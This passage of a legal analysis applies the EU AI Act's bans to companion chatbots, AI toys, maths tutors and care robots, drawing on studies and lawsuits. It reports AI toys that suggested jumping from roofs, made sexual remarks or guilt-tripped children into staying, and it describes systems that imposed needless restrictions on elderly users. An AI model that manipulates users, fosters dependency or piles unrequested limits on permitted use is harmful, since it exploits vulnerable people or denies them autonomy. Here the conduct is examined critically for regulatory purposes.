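A provider that labels its chatbot a wellness product avoids these duties but not Article 5, which applies whatever purpose the provider declares. But a provider that insists its chatbot is not treatment can hardly invoke the exception for medical treatment when an authority investigates.

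Gennari and Palmieri want regulators to consider what a companion does as well as what its provider claims. They propose five indicators:

- it gives tailored guidance about distress, anxiety or self-harm;
- it uses methods similar to counselling, such as coping strategies;
- it remembers users and adapts to them;
- users will foreseeably rely on it in place of professional care or alongside it;
- vulnerable people use it or are likely to.

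A combination of these indicators, not necessarily all of them, would create a presumption that health regulation is relevant. But ChatGPT, as Purohit and Heuer's interviewees use it, arguably meets all five. If that made it a medical device, its provider might block all conversations about mental health, and people on a four-month waiting list would lose the help they have. Gennari and Palmieri do not want to treat every companion as a medical device, but their proposal needs a clearer threshold to prevent this. The proposal is more convincing for a wellness app that imitates therapy throughout.

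It could become less certain that Article 5 applies to chatbots that are medical devices. Gennari and Palmieri report that the Commission proposed in late 2025 to move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, where the 2026 amendment put machinery. If the move went ahead and the legislature did not make clear that Article 5 still applies, the literal reading that might exempt some care robots from the bans could extend to high-risk therapy chatbots.

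### When protection goes too far

A provider that fears the AI Act's highest fines may decide that serving disabled users is not worth the risk. It could exclude people with mental illness in its terms of use, require relatives to approve users' decisions, or remove any feature that might encourage attachment.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, describe how such restrictions feel to users. They studied 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment who used AI for purposes such as health advice, memory training and company. They interviewed 31 directly and relied on relatives or doctors for the other 14. Some systems avoided firm answers, cut conversations short or required a relative's approval. One man could not change the time of his own reminder without a second person's face scan.

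Almost all the participants with mild impairment had difficulties with such measures. A man whose system kept prompting him to consult his family said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A woman complained that the accessibility features had become barriers, because tasks she used to do alone now took many steps and involved other people.

Meng and colleagues consider protective limits necessary for people with severe impairment, who seldom seemed to object to them. But all the evidence about these people came from carers and doctors. The researchers warn that someone who does not complain may have adapted to the limits, may have a carer who deals with the system for them, or may no longer be able to object.

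Leaving these users unprotected would also be wrong. A person with dementia may act on bad medical advice before anyone notices, and the woman with depression may buy the headband. Some users also find it hard to stop chatting. A 72-year-old woman told Meng and colleagues that she sometimes did not want to end a conversation because it felt like having someone with her. A man whose doctor knew he was "quite addicted to the internet" seemed content with a chatbot that sent him away after a while, but another user with the same diagnosis might find that limit insulting.

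Providers can comply with Article 5 without excluding disabled people. The European Commission's examples of harmful chatbots involve sales and dangerous behaviour, and paragraph 121 protects systems that help disabled people in daily life. A provider can keep reminders, a patient tone and night-time availability while removing sales offers from conversations about distress. Excluding disabled people in the terms of use would protect them and the provider much less, because many would use the chatbot anyway, some without thinking of themselves as disabled, and the provider could foresee this.

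Time limits and family approval are harder to get right. Providers should let users help decide on them, review them as a person's condition changes, and reserve them for decisions with serious consequences. Changing the time of a reminder should not require a relative's approval, though changing a medication dose might. Meng and colleagues cite the principle of "dignity of risk", which holds that people with cognitive disabilities should be able to make choices and take reasonable risks. The principle is least persuasive when someone is suicidal. Purohit and Heuer's interviewees considered chatbots inadequate for such crises, so a provider should direct the user to human help whatever settings the user has chosen.

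## Tutors, toys and companion chatbots for children

Adults with dementia or depression can reasonably object to protection they did not ask for, but few people would say the same of a six-year-old. Under the vulnerability ban, children need not show that they are vulnerable. In paragraph 105 of the Guidelines, the European Commission connects children's immaturity with how easily they bond with AI systems, which makes them easier to manipulate and more prone to addictive behaviour.

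In one of the Commission's two examples, a toy offers praise and digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, exploring high shelves or handling sharp objects. An authority would have little trouble showing that the ban covers this toy, because climbing a bookcase is a clear change in behaviour and a fall is a clear harm.

The other example is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives personalised rewards at unpredictable moments. Psychologists call this variable reinforcement. People keep trying for longer when any attempt might bring a reward than when they know exactly what earns one, even after the rewards stop. According to the Commission, such a game exploits the fact that children have little self-control, give in to pressure, want immediate gratification and do not think far ahead. The harm builds up slowly, through lost sleep and exercise,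 poor concentration and worse results at school.

The evidence for this second kind of harm is weaker than the Commission implies. In paragraph 116, the Commission links addictive reward schedules to depression, citing a meta-analysis of adolescents' social media use. The meta-analysis did not cover games or chatbots, and it found only an association, so it cannot show whether heavy use makes teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers use social media more.

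Neither example justifies banning toys, games or learning applications in general. In paragraph 121, the Commission lists AI systems that support children "in their learning and in games" among those the ban does not cover. But a company cannot avoid the ban just by calling its product educational.

### What testers found in AI toys

Some toys on sale have come close to the Commission's first example. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, reports tests of three talking toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. One tester, using an account for an eight-year-old, told Miko 3 about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. The robot suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, with a reminder to be safe. It offered no reward and set no challenge, so this looks more like a failed safeguard than exploitation. A company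 that learned of such answers and changed nothing would be harder to defend.

The testers rated 27 per cent of the toys' outputs as unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm and drugs. They deliberately raised difficult subjects, so an ordinary child would probably hear such remarks less often. In the organisation's poll of American parents, only 4 per cent of those whose children used AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, but a third were unsure.

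The toys also encouraged attachment. When a tester told Bondu they were worried about using it too much, it insisted that it was "real as your friend". When a tester with an account for a six-year-old ignored Bondu, it sent several messages to restart the conversation. Some toys present themselves as constantly available but limit free use to 30 hours a month, so a child may become attached to the toy before her parents have to decide whether to pay. According to Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box*, most parents do not want AI toys to act as their children's friends.

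*Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), paid particular attention to how toys respond when a child wants to stop playing. It fully tested Miko 3, Curio's talking rocket Grok and FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma. Miko and Grok sometimes discouraged the researchers from leaving. Miko once looked scared and shook its body. When a researcher said, "I want to play with my friends," it started a nursery rhyme video. The researchers could not tell whether the company intended this to draw children back, but under the vulnerability ban a distorting effect is enough, even if unintended.

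Miko also gave users "gems" for playing every day. After each exchange it displayed four suggestions, and the last was sometimes for content that required a $14.99 monthly subscription, even if the family didn't have one. Its app showed parents 19 minutes of use for a week in which the researchers had used the robot for more than an hour. A parent who relied on that figure could easily miss compulsive use.

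Both studies used adult testers, so their results show what the toys do, but not how long a real five-year-old would stay after Miko made a scared face or how she would feel about leaving the toy.

FoloToy suspended sales in 2025 after PIRG found that the company's Kumma bear would talk about sex at length. When PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). But a plastic bunny from Alilo, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row. Kumma's improvement suggests that better safeguards are feasible, and Alilo could no longer call such answers unforeseeable.

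In November 2026 more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children. They had found listings that promoted toys for three-year-olds but showed age settings of 16 to 18. In the EU, such a setting would be a poor defence if the advertising showed a toddler. According to the advocacy group Fairplay, Amazon had removed toys from Miko, Curio, Alilo and other companies by 3 December (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). AI companions for adults stayed on sale. California will soon impose a four-year ban on the sale of AI toys for children (KQED, *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*).

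### How a tutor keeps a pupil working

Holding a child's attention is easier to justify in an AI tutor than in a toy, because a pupil who gives up on fractions will not learn them. However, tutors and toys often use the same methods to do it.

Praise rewards effort at once, long before a school report could, but its effect depends on what the tutor praises. In experiments that Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck published in 1998, children whom adults had praised for being clever persisted less after a failure than children praised for working hard. A streak counts the consecutive days a pupil has practised. It makes skipping a day feel like a loss, and the loss feels greater after 90 days than after three.

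A persona gives the tutor a name, a voice and perhaps a cartoon face, so a child might practise with a friendly fox instead of a worksheet. Memory lets the tutor return to a mistake the child made days earlier, but it may also store what she said about her parents' divorce. With adaptive difficulty, the software uses her earlier answers to estimate how likely she is to solve each type of problem, then picks one that is challenging but not so hard that she gives up.

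Each feature can serve learning or time spent in the app, and the child may not be able to tell which. If a company trained its tutor to maximise time in the app, the software might give her easy problems whenever she seemed about to leave, and she would feel successful but learn little. An authority would therefore want to know what the company measured when it chose between two versions of the tutor.

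### Three tutors under the vulnerability ban

Suppose three companies sell AI maths tutors to families. The first tutor counts streaks, the second shows disappointment when the child stops, and the third becomes the child's confidant and charges a monthly subscription.

| Tutor | Exploits a weakness due to age | Materially distorts behaviour | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts streaks | Doubtful, since exploitation has to be harmful | Doubtful for a short daily session | Unlikely |
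| Shows disappointment | Easy to show for a young child | Likely if she keeps working after she wanted to stop | Contested |
| Becomes a paid confidant | Likely if the company designed the bond | Contested | Contested, but potentially serious |

The streak tutor, which sets a ten-year-old 15 minutes of practice a day, is lawful. It uses his dislike of losing what he has built up, and he may have less self-control than an adult. But streaks work on adults too, and exploitation in the Commission's sense has to be harmful. The boy knows exactly what he must do to keep his streak, unlike the players of the Commission's game, who never know when the next reward will come. He may sometimes practise when he would rather play football, but the same is true of most homework.

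A few design choices could change that. If the daily target rose from 15 minutes to an hour, with a midnight deadline and warnings at 11 p.m., he might regularly lose sleep. If the app also sold him a "repair" for a broken streak, the company would profit from the anxiety it had created. A streak that pauses for illness and holidays would build the same habit with much less risk.

When a seven-year-old tells her AI tutor, a cartoon fox, that she is finished, its ears droop and it says it had hoped for one more problem. She may well believe that she has hurt its feelings, so the design exploits a vulnerability due to her age. A 16-year-old would probably recognise that the fox is only a cartoon, so an authority would need stronger evidence that his age made him susceptible.

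The company could use its own logs to check whether the fox distorts her behaviour, by comparing how long children stay after a sad reply and after a plain goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues ran this kind of comparison with adults and companion chatbots, and found that guilt kept people talking longer. The size of the effect may be different in children.

The case against the fox is weakest on harm. Ten extra minutes of fractions do not harm a child significantly, even if the method is unpleasant. The ban could apply if the fox kept many children up late every night, or if some became so anxious about letting it down that they could not put the tablet away. An authority could cite paragraph 115, where the European Commission considers that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children.

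The confidant is the most difficult of the three. A boy of 13 starts by asking for help with equations. When he mentions being bullied, the tutor asks about it the next day and tells him he can always talk to it. After six months he tells it things he tells nobody else. His parents pay 15 euros a month, and he begs them not to cancel.

The company exploits his age if it designed the persona to form this bond, because the Commission names children's tendency to form attachments as a vulnerability. The company could reply that he needed someone to talk to. That would be a good reply if the tutor encouraged him to tell his parents or a teacher about the bullying, but a poor one if it promised to keep his secrets.

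His parents' decision to pay does not count as a distortion, because they are not in the vulnerable group, but his pleading might. Harm to "another person" does count, so the cost to the parents is relevant, though 15 euros a month would rarely be significant. Harm to the boy himself would make a stronger case, if he has stopped seeing friends or becomes seriously distressed whenever the subscription runs out. As with adult companions, an authority would have to separate the effect of the tutor from that of the bullying, which could have isolated him on its own.

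*The Double-Edged Sword*, a policy brief on the Commission's Futurium website, would sort these products by type, with emotionally adaptive companions in the highest risk tier and homework tutors in the middle. That gives companies a simple rule, but the confidant began as a homework tutor and would need reclassifying by about the second month. The brief also cites research in which children as young as four could tell AI from people but still treated it socially. If that is right, telling a child that a tutor is a machine does little to prevent the child from bonding with it.

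### Whether good results excuse the method

The fox's maker might argue that its pupils learn more, and that a child who briefly feels guilty will later be glad she can do fractions. Paragraph 130 of the European Commission's Guidelines seems to offer some support for this argument. The Commission considers an AI system that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language faster not to be manipulative, as long as it operates transparently and users can freely make an informed choice to use it.

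The example depends on consent as well as results. An adult can choose to let an app influence her in ways she will not notice, because she can understand the offer and cancel when she likes. A seven-year-old can agree to play with an AI fox, but she can't give informed consent to a technique that works because she does not understand it.

The Commission does not say whether her parents' consent would be enough. It mentions a legal representative's consent only for medical treatment. Data protection law lets parents authorise online services to process a young child's data, and sets the age for the child's own consent at 16 unless a member state lowers it to as little as 13. But agreeing to let the service store her answers does not mean agreeing to let it make her feel guilty, and parents who sign up for a maths tutor may never learn that the fox does this. Even well-informed parents cannot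 give her the awareness that the language-learning example requires of the user.

Unlike a young child, a 15-year-old preparing for an exam can understand a notice that the app uses streaks and reminders to make him practise, and can decide whether he wants that. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child refers to children's "evolving capacities", and a provider could respect them by explaining each technique in simple words and letting the pupil turn it off. The pupil would not have a real choice if turning a technique off made the fox cry.

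Consent also matters less under the vulnerability ban, which applies even without a manipulative technique. The ban protects children partly because they are less able to decide for themselves, so it would be odd if a child's agreement could excuse exploiting her.

Learning results can still matter, because they affect whether there is significant harm. Some frustration is unavoidable in learning fractions, just as some stress is unavoidable in quitting with the Commission's chatbot for smokers. The fox's sadness is avoidable, since the tutor could say goodbye cheerfully and present the same problem the next day. Progress in maths also would not make up for a very different loss, such as the loss of the boy's friendships. Good results therefore help to justify a tutor's demands on a pupil, but do much less to justify pressure that learning does not require.

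A company that relies on this defence should also show that its pupils have learned something. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey. They practised maths without AI, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away answers. All of them then took an exam without AI. Compared with pupils who had practised without AI, those with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam. Those with the hint-giving version did 127 per cent better in practice and about the same in the exam.

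The experiment covered four sessions at one school with a model from 2023, and today's tutors may teach better. It did not test streaks, personas or attachment. But it shows that marks earned inside an app can be a poor measure of learning. It also suggests that pupils may rely on a tool without noticing, because those who did worse in the exam did not think they had learned less. Doing worse in one exam is not significant harm under Article 5, but the result weakens a company's defence if it uses figures from its own exercises to justify its tutor's pressure on children.

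### The Character.AI case

Teenagers can also find AI companions without using a tutor or toy. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by the same non-profit that tested Miko 3, found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used companions for social interaction or relationships. The survey does not show how many of these teenagers had come to depend on them.

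In the best-known lawsuit over such a companion, a mother sued Character.AI and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. He had been talking to a chatbot on Character.AI for months. Browning (2026) recounts in *Stealing Hearts, and Data* that the chatbot was modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that others brought similar suits in New York, Texas and Colorado. The companies settled the Florida case in January 2026, so no court ruled on the allegation that the chatbot had encouraged the boy's suicide.

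The Act's bans did not yet apply when he died, and the conversations took place in the United States. Saar's *Deathly Chatbots Under the AI Act* still applies the Act to the case. Under Article 6, Character.AI is not a high-risk system, because Annex III classifies systems by field of use, not by their effect on users. The company would therefore have no duty under the Act to arrange human oversight.

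Saar doubts that Article 5 clearly applies either, because the company did not explicitly design Character.AI to exploit vulnerabilities or distort behaviour. This reading is too strict, since the vulnerability ban does not require such intent. Saar argues more persuasively that a harmful pattern may emerge only over months, from what a particular user writes, so a provider may not be able to detect it before launch. That could excuse the provider of a new product, but less easily once it has millions of conversations to examine and has received complaints.

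Saar would rather add chatbots that significantly influence users' emotions or judgement to the high-risk list in Annex III than prohibit them. Providers would then have to assess the risks before anyone was hurt, which the bans do not directly require. The Commission could not easily add these chatbots alone, because Article 7 lets it add new uses only within the areas the annex already covers. Adding a new area would require legislation.

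If a case with the same allegations arose in the EU today, an authority could easily show that a 14-year-old is a child whose tendency to form attachments counts as a vulnerability due to age, and that a death is significant harm.

The company would contest the rest. It could say that its characters talk to adults in the same way and do not exploit anyone's youth. Whether that defence held would depend on what information the system had about the boy. If he had given his age or written about school, and the character carried on a romance with him, the authority would have good evidence of exploitation. To show that the system distorted his behaviour, the authority would need records of how his life changed, such as whether he withdrew from friends and activities as his use increased.

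Causation would be the hardest point to establish, as in the case of the Belgian man who had confided in the chatbot Eliza. The company would point to other troubles in the boy's life, but the authority needs only a plausible link. The conversations would be the most important evidence, especially the character's replies when the boy mentioned suicide.

Accounts differ on whether he knew the character was not a real person. Saar refers to an allegation that he did not, but Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in 2024 that he did. If he did not know, a case under the manipulation ban would be stronger. The vulnerability ban does not require deception, so an authority could use it even if he knew.

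The company would have to explain what it did to protect minors. Before November 2025, it might have argued that keeping them out of open-ended chats was not feasible. It then closed those chats to users under 18, so any competitor that still allows children to use them would have difficulty making that argument.

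## Emotion recognition by tutors and care robots

To act against a companion like the one in the Florida case, an authority has to prove a change in behaviour and a serious harm. The emotion recognition ban in Article 5(1)(f) requires neither. Whether a tutor or care robot breaks this ban depends on what the system reads, where and why.

### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. *Biometric data* are personal data that software extracts from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as face, voice, posture, heartbeat or typing rhythm. In data protection law, such data must also allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act drops that condition, so a pupil's frown can count as biometric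 data even if the AI tutor cannot identify her by her face.

The European Commission interprets "emotions" broadly in paragraphs 247 to 249 of the Guidelines. A provider cannot avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude". The Commission's examples of banned uses include measuring employees' boredom and students' interest and attention. Pain and fatigue are physical states, not emotions, so the ban does not cover a camera that detects a pupil falling asleep.

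Software may also register that a pupil is smiling, as long as nobody uses this to infer that she is happy. This distinction is hard to maintain. Suppose tutoring software gives a teacher a chart showing that a girl frowned for 22 minutes of a 40-minute lesson, and leaves him to interpret it. The software has not named an emotion, but it is hard to think of a use for the chart other than inferring how she felt, so the ban probably covers it.

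According to paragraph 251, the ban covers a system that infers emotions from how someone types but not one that infers them from what they write, because the content of written text is not biometric data.

### Doubts about the science

Recital 44 explains the ban partly by "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the same person may express them differently on different days. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) similarly argues that facial movements sometimes accompany particular emotions, but that the evidence does not show that an expression reliably indicates one emotion regardless of context. A pupil may frown because she is bored, because she is concentrating or because the sun is in her eyes.

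Recognising emotion in voices is not much easier. In *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, He, Qi and colleagues (2025) played GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, 174 clips of actors speaking neutral sentences in a happy or an angry voice. Among the clips for which the model gave an answer, it correctly identified 84.6 per cent of the happy ones and 48.3 per cent of the angry ones. It evidently leaned towards "happy", and did no better than chance on the angry clips. Newer models may do better, but anger is easier to recognise when an actor performs it on request than when a nine-year-old is trying to hide it.

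Lasser-Chere and colleagues object that the Act expresses doubt about this science yet keeps "emotion recognition" as a legal category. They would call it "biometric pattern classification". But the definition depends on a system's purpose, not its accuracy, so a webcam tutor that detects boredom is illegal whether it is wrong half the time or always right. Better accuracy would not remove the case for the ban, because Recital 44 also cites the intrusion into people's private feelings and the power that employers and schools have over them.

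### The two places and the exception

The European Commission defines a workplace in paragraph 254 as any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks for an employer or another organisation. This covers trainees, volunteers, self-employed people and job applicants. A care home is therefore a workplace for its carers, though not for its residents. A sheltered workshop that employs disabled people is also a workplace, so an assistant that is allowed to read an employee's mood at home is not allowed to do so in the workshop.

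Under paragraph 255, education institutions can be public or private, teach online or in person, and serve any age group. National authorities normally accredit them, and they may award certificates. An accredited online school clearly qualifies, but a tutoring company that prepares children for exams without awarding certificates might not, even if the children attend every afternoon.

The Commission reads the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly. Therapeutic use means using medical devices that carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Safety covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft. The use must be strictly necessary and limited in time and scale, there must be no less intrusive alternative, and the institution may not use the data for anything else. Monitoring general well-being does not qualify, nor do systems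 intended to detect burnout or depression at work or in school.

So a school worried about its pupils' mental health cannot have an AI tutor scan every face for sadness. Scanning might spot a child whom everyone else has missed, but it could also flag many pupils who are not depressed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pupils are depressed, and the software finds 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the others. It would flag 16 depressed pupils and 98 who are not, and teachers would have to talk to all 114 to tell them apart.

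Another objection is that the exception permits emotion recognition mainly in places where people are least able to refuse it, such as psychiatric wards and special schools. An institution may also call a system therapeutic when it mostly saves staff time. The Commission's conditions would prevent much of this, but they appear only in non-binding guidelines, while Article 5 itself just refers to "medical or safety reasons". A special school that wants a therapy robot to read autistic pupils' faces should have to show that the therapy needs this function, and a child who dislikes the camera should get equally good help without it.

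### Seven cases

| System | Does the ban apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A school's AI tutor reads boredom by webcam | Yes | It infers an emotion from the face in an education institution, and better teaching is not a medical or safety reason |
| Parents buy the same tutor for use at home | No | A family home is not an education institution |
| A school sets the same tutor as homework | Yes | The school requires its use, so the pupil is under the school's power even at home |
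| A tutor infers frustration from typed words | No, in the Commission's reading | The content of text is not biometric data |
| An aid helps an autistic pupil read other people's emotions | Probably not | The Commission treats this as a medical reason |
| A care robot reads a resident's mood | No | The resident is neither at work nor in education |
| The same robot also captures staff | Not if this is incidental and the home has safeguards | The system's main objective is not to assess employees |

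The second and third cases follow from the Commission's example of a language-learning app, which is lawful when someone uses it independently and prohibited when an education institution requires it. Many real arrangements fall in between. If a teacher only "recommends" the webcam tutor but builds the next lesson on its exercises, pupils effectively have to use it. Letting them switch the camera off would be only a partial safeguard, because a child may leave it on to avoid being asked why she turned it off. Providers would do better to sell schools a version without emotion recognition.

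Parents could also forward the home tutor's weekly boredom report to the school. If a teacher then used it to choose a child's maths group, the school would be relying on the kind of inference it may not make itself. Article 5 does not address this directly, but a court could reasonably treat this as the school using the tutor's emotion recognition.

An autistic pupil might use glasses that tell him when a classmate looks annoyed. The Commission names help for autistic students, and better accessibility for blind or deaf people, as medical reasons. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that therapeutic use means CE-marked medical devices, because many such aids would not be medical devices. Accessibility is best read as a separate ground, since the pupil would otherwise lose a tool that the Commission evidently wants him to have. The glasses also read the emotions of classmates and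 teachers, who have no medical need for this, so the glasses should show the results only to the pupil and store nothing.

A care robot's camera will inevitably capture the carers who wash and dress a resident. In paragraph 270, the Commission accepts that such a system might also infer the carers' emotions, but expects the deployer to take precautions against this and to make sure that employees do not suffer for it. The robot could, for example, stop its analysis whenever a carer enters the room. If the manager instead used the robot to check who had sounded irritable on the night shift, the home would be inferring workers' emotions and the ban would apply.

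Article 2(11) also lets member states keep or adopt laws that protect workers better, and the Commission mentions a national rule banning emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes. The Act contains no matching clause for pupils or residents.

### What applies outside the ban

Where Article 5(1)(f) does not apply, Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating, at the latest when they are first exposed to it. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The care home must inform its residents in a form accessible to them. One explanation on the day the robot arrives would satisfy the wording but achieve little for a woman with dementia, who may have forgotten it by the next morning.

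It is less clear who must tell the child when the tutor is used at home. Her parents don't have to, because private users are not deployers, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm. However, the law firm Stephenson Harwood lists a wearable that infers mood and a game that captures a player's expressions among the systems covered by Article 50(3). People mostly use such products privately, so these examples make sense only if the company that runs the service can be the deployer. The same should hold for a company that runs a tutor from its own servers and decides how the tutor uses the webcam. Otherwise, Article 50(3) would not require anyone to tell the child, although data protection law would still require information about how her data is used.

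Emotion recognition systems that the ban does not cover are high-risk, and the duties for them apply from December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood, even if nobody else sees the results. Under the same draft, AI companions that work with language are not high-risk in themselves, but may become so if their provider intends them to read emotions from voice or video calls. An update that adds this feature to a text companion could therefore make it high-risk.

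The Commission points out in paragraph 266 that the manipulation and vulnerability bans can already apply. For example, they can apply if a care robot detects loneliness in a resident's voice and uses those moments to sell her things she cannot afford.

### The gap for text

Horiuchi illustrates the boundary of the emotion recognition ban with an employer who receives a score that marks a job applicant as emotionally unstable. The score could come from a wearable device that records neural signals, or from the applicant's writing and old online posts. The applicant faces the same judgement either way, but under the Commission's interpretation, the ban applies only if the score uses biometric data.

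As Horiuchi notes, Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data. The Commission reads the ban as limited to inferences from biometric data, for consistency with the definition in Article 3(39) and with the rules on high-risk systems and transparency. Recital 44 supports this reading, since it links the risk of discrimination and intrusion to such inferences. However, the legislature defined the term "emotion recognition system" and did not use it in the ban, which counts against the Commission's reading. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point, and a company that sells schools a text-based mood detector risks breaching the ban if the Court rejects that reading.

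*Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) presents a system that predicts a speaker's next emotional state and can decline to predict when its uncertainty is too high. The paper notes that the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition does not categorically cover inference from text alone, which makes up most of its experiments. It still recommends telling people that they are being monitored and having a human review high-stakes predictions.

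There is a decent argument for treating text differently, because a pupil chooses her words but cannot easily stop her face or voice from showing what she feels. A ban on reading emotion in text might also stop a tutor from responding sensibly to "I hate this, I'm so stupid". The argument is weaker when a school collects such remarks. If a tutor turned a year of typed conversations into a weekly frustration score for the head teacher, it would expose the child's feelings to the same authority as a webcam would, and perhaps reveal more.

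The boundary between biometric and other data is also hard to apply when both come from the same keyboard. The tutor uses biometric data if it infers frustration because the girl hits the keys faster and in bursts, but not if it notices only that she has answered four questions wrongly. The time she takes before each answer is harder to classify, because it is a fact about her behaviour but most tutors record it only to choose the next exercise. An authority should ask whether the tutor treats the delay as a sign of difficulty with fractions or of her mood.

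Horiuchi would make duties depend on the judgement about a person's mind rather than on the data behind it. Providers could not avoid those duties by calling the result "engagement". If a system's monitoring of attention affected discipline or access to education, the system would need testing for that use, independent review and a way for the pupil to challenge the result. This would close much of the gap while still letting a tutor respond to an unhappy sentence. But it is a proposal for legislators, and Horiuchi acknowledges that nobody has tested its thresholds empirically. If it replaced the present ban, it could also weaken pupils' protection against webcam monitoring, because it would permit some uses that Article 5 now forbids.

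### Voice models that hear words and tone together

Older voice assistants turned speech into text and passed only the text to a language model. A tutor built this way has only the child's words to work from, as if she had typed them, unless the transcript includes notes such as "crying". Many newer models process the sound directly, so they also receive pitch, pauses and laughter. In a tutor that uses one of these models, biometric data from the child's voice may shape every reply.

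In a footnote to paragraph 242, the Commission suggests that a system placed on the market may count as inferring emotions simply because the technology is "capable of inferring emotions". Taken literally, this would prevent companies from selling schools almost any tutor built on the newer models. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 3(39), which refers to a system's purpose. But the provider's stated purpose can't decide the matter alone, because a company could then advertise a system as a "maths tutor" without disclosing that it adapts to signs of emotion such as sighs.

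A fairer test would examine how the tutor responds to tone of voice. An authority could record the sentence "I don't get this one" in a flat, a cheerful and a tearful voice and play all three to the tutor. If the tutor comforts only the tearful speaker, it has inferred a feeling from sound, even if it never names or stores the feeling. A tutor that speaks more quietly to a child who whispers is only responding to a readily apparent feature of the child's voice.

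He and colleagues used a similar method to test whether a speaker's voice affects a model's decisions. They had 43 synthetic voices speak the same sentence about being a great construction worker, and asked GPT-4o whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 65 per cent of the male voices and 34.8 per cent of the female ones, although nobody had asked it to consider gender. Some variations of the experiment showed less bias or none. The result concerns gender rather than emotion, but it shows that a voice can influence a model's output without anyone intending it.

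Telling the model not to read emotions may not be enough. In the test with the actors, it was told to refuse requests about a workplace or school. All the clips were set in a workplace, but it refused for only 43.1 per cent of them. It always refused when given transcripts instead of sound. He et al. also point out that a general-purpose model may not have information about where it is being used. Schools, and companies that build tutors for them, do have that information.

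They recommend "least privilege", a principle from computer security under which each part of a system gets only the information it needs. A maths tutor can work from a transcript, but a tutor that teaches French pronunciation has to hear the pupil. In 2025, He and colleagues still considered how to give such a model the sounds it needs while withholding signs of emotion an open research problem. Until there is a reliable way to do this, the pronunciation tutor's provider should at least run the three-voices test before selling the tutor to a school.

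### Reading emotions and simulating them

These rules can produce an odd result. A cartoon fox tutor that read a seven-year-old's emotions from her face in class would be illegal, even if it never feigned sadness when she wanted to stop doing fractions. A company could avoid both the ban and the high-risk rules for emotion recognition systems by removing the camera, even if the fox still drooped its ears and looked heartbroken every evening when she wanted to stop.

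One could object that the Act's emotion rules cover systems that read users' emotions, when they should cover systems that simulate emotion. In tests by De Freitas and colleagues, guilt-laden goodbyes kept adults talking even though the system did not read their faces or voices. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmth of the model's own replies produced attachment. The Act has no separate ban or high-risk category for simulated emotion. Outside the manipulation and vulnerability bans, it mainly requires the provider to make clear to users that they are interacting with an AI.

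The best argument for restricting emotion recognition more than simulated emotion is that the two wrong people in different ways. A system that reads a pupil's face takes information she did not choose to give and passes it to an institution she cannot easily leave. A general ban on simulating emotion would be far too broad, since it would cover puppet shows and audiobooks. When simulated emotion does serious harm, the Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities can still apply.

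This reply justifies not banning simulated emotion outright, but not the lack of lighter duties. From December 2027, the provider of a mood-reading smartwatch will have to assess and manage its risks before selling it, but the provider of a text companion will not have that duty merely because the companion tells a lonely child it is sad without him.

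## Who enforces the bans, and which laws address emotional dependency directly

The AI Act leaves most enforcement of the bans, including against companion AI companies, to national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with EU rules. Each member state had to name at least one such authority for AI by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. The power to fine companies for breaching Article 5 took effect the same day, six months after the bans began to apply.

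### From a complaint to an EU-wide withdrawal

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to an authority. The complainant need not be a customer or a victim, which matters when the victim has dementia or is six years old. The 79-year-old widow who spends 375 euros a month on calls to her AI companion may never complain, but her daughter or the day centre she no longer visits could. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act does not entitle the daughter to a decision or create a claim for compensation.

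If the authority takes up the case, the EU's general regulation on market surveillance lets it demand documents and data from the company and obtain the product under a false identity. An inspector could sign up as a lonely woman of 79 and see what sales pitches the companion gives her, much as BEUC's testers did with invented users.

An authority that finds a breach orders the company to correct the system or take it off the market within at most 15 working days. If the company also sells the system in other countries, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market. The other member states then have 30 days to object, rather than the three months allowed for most breaches of the Act. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other member states have to act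 against the system too.

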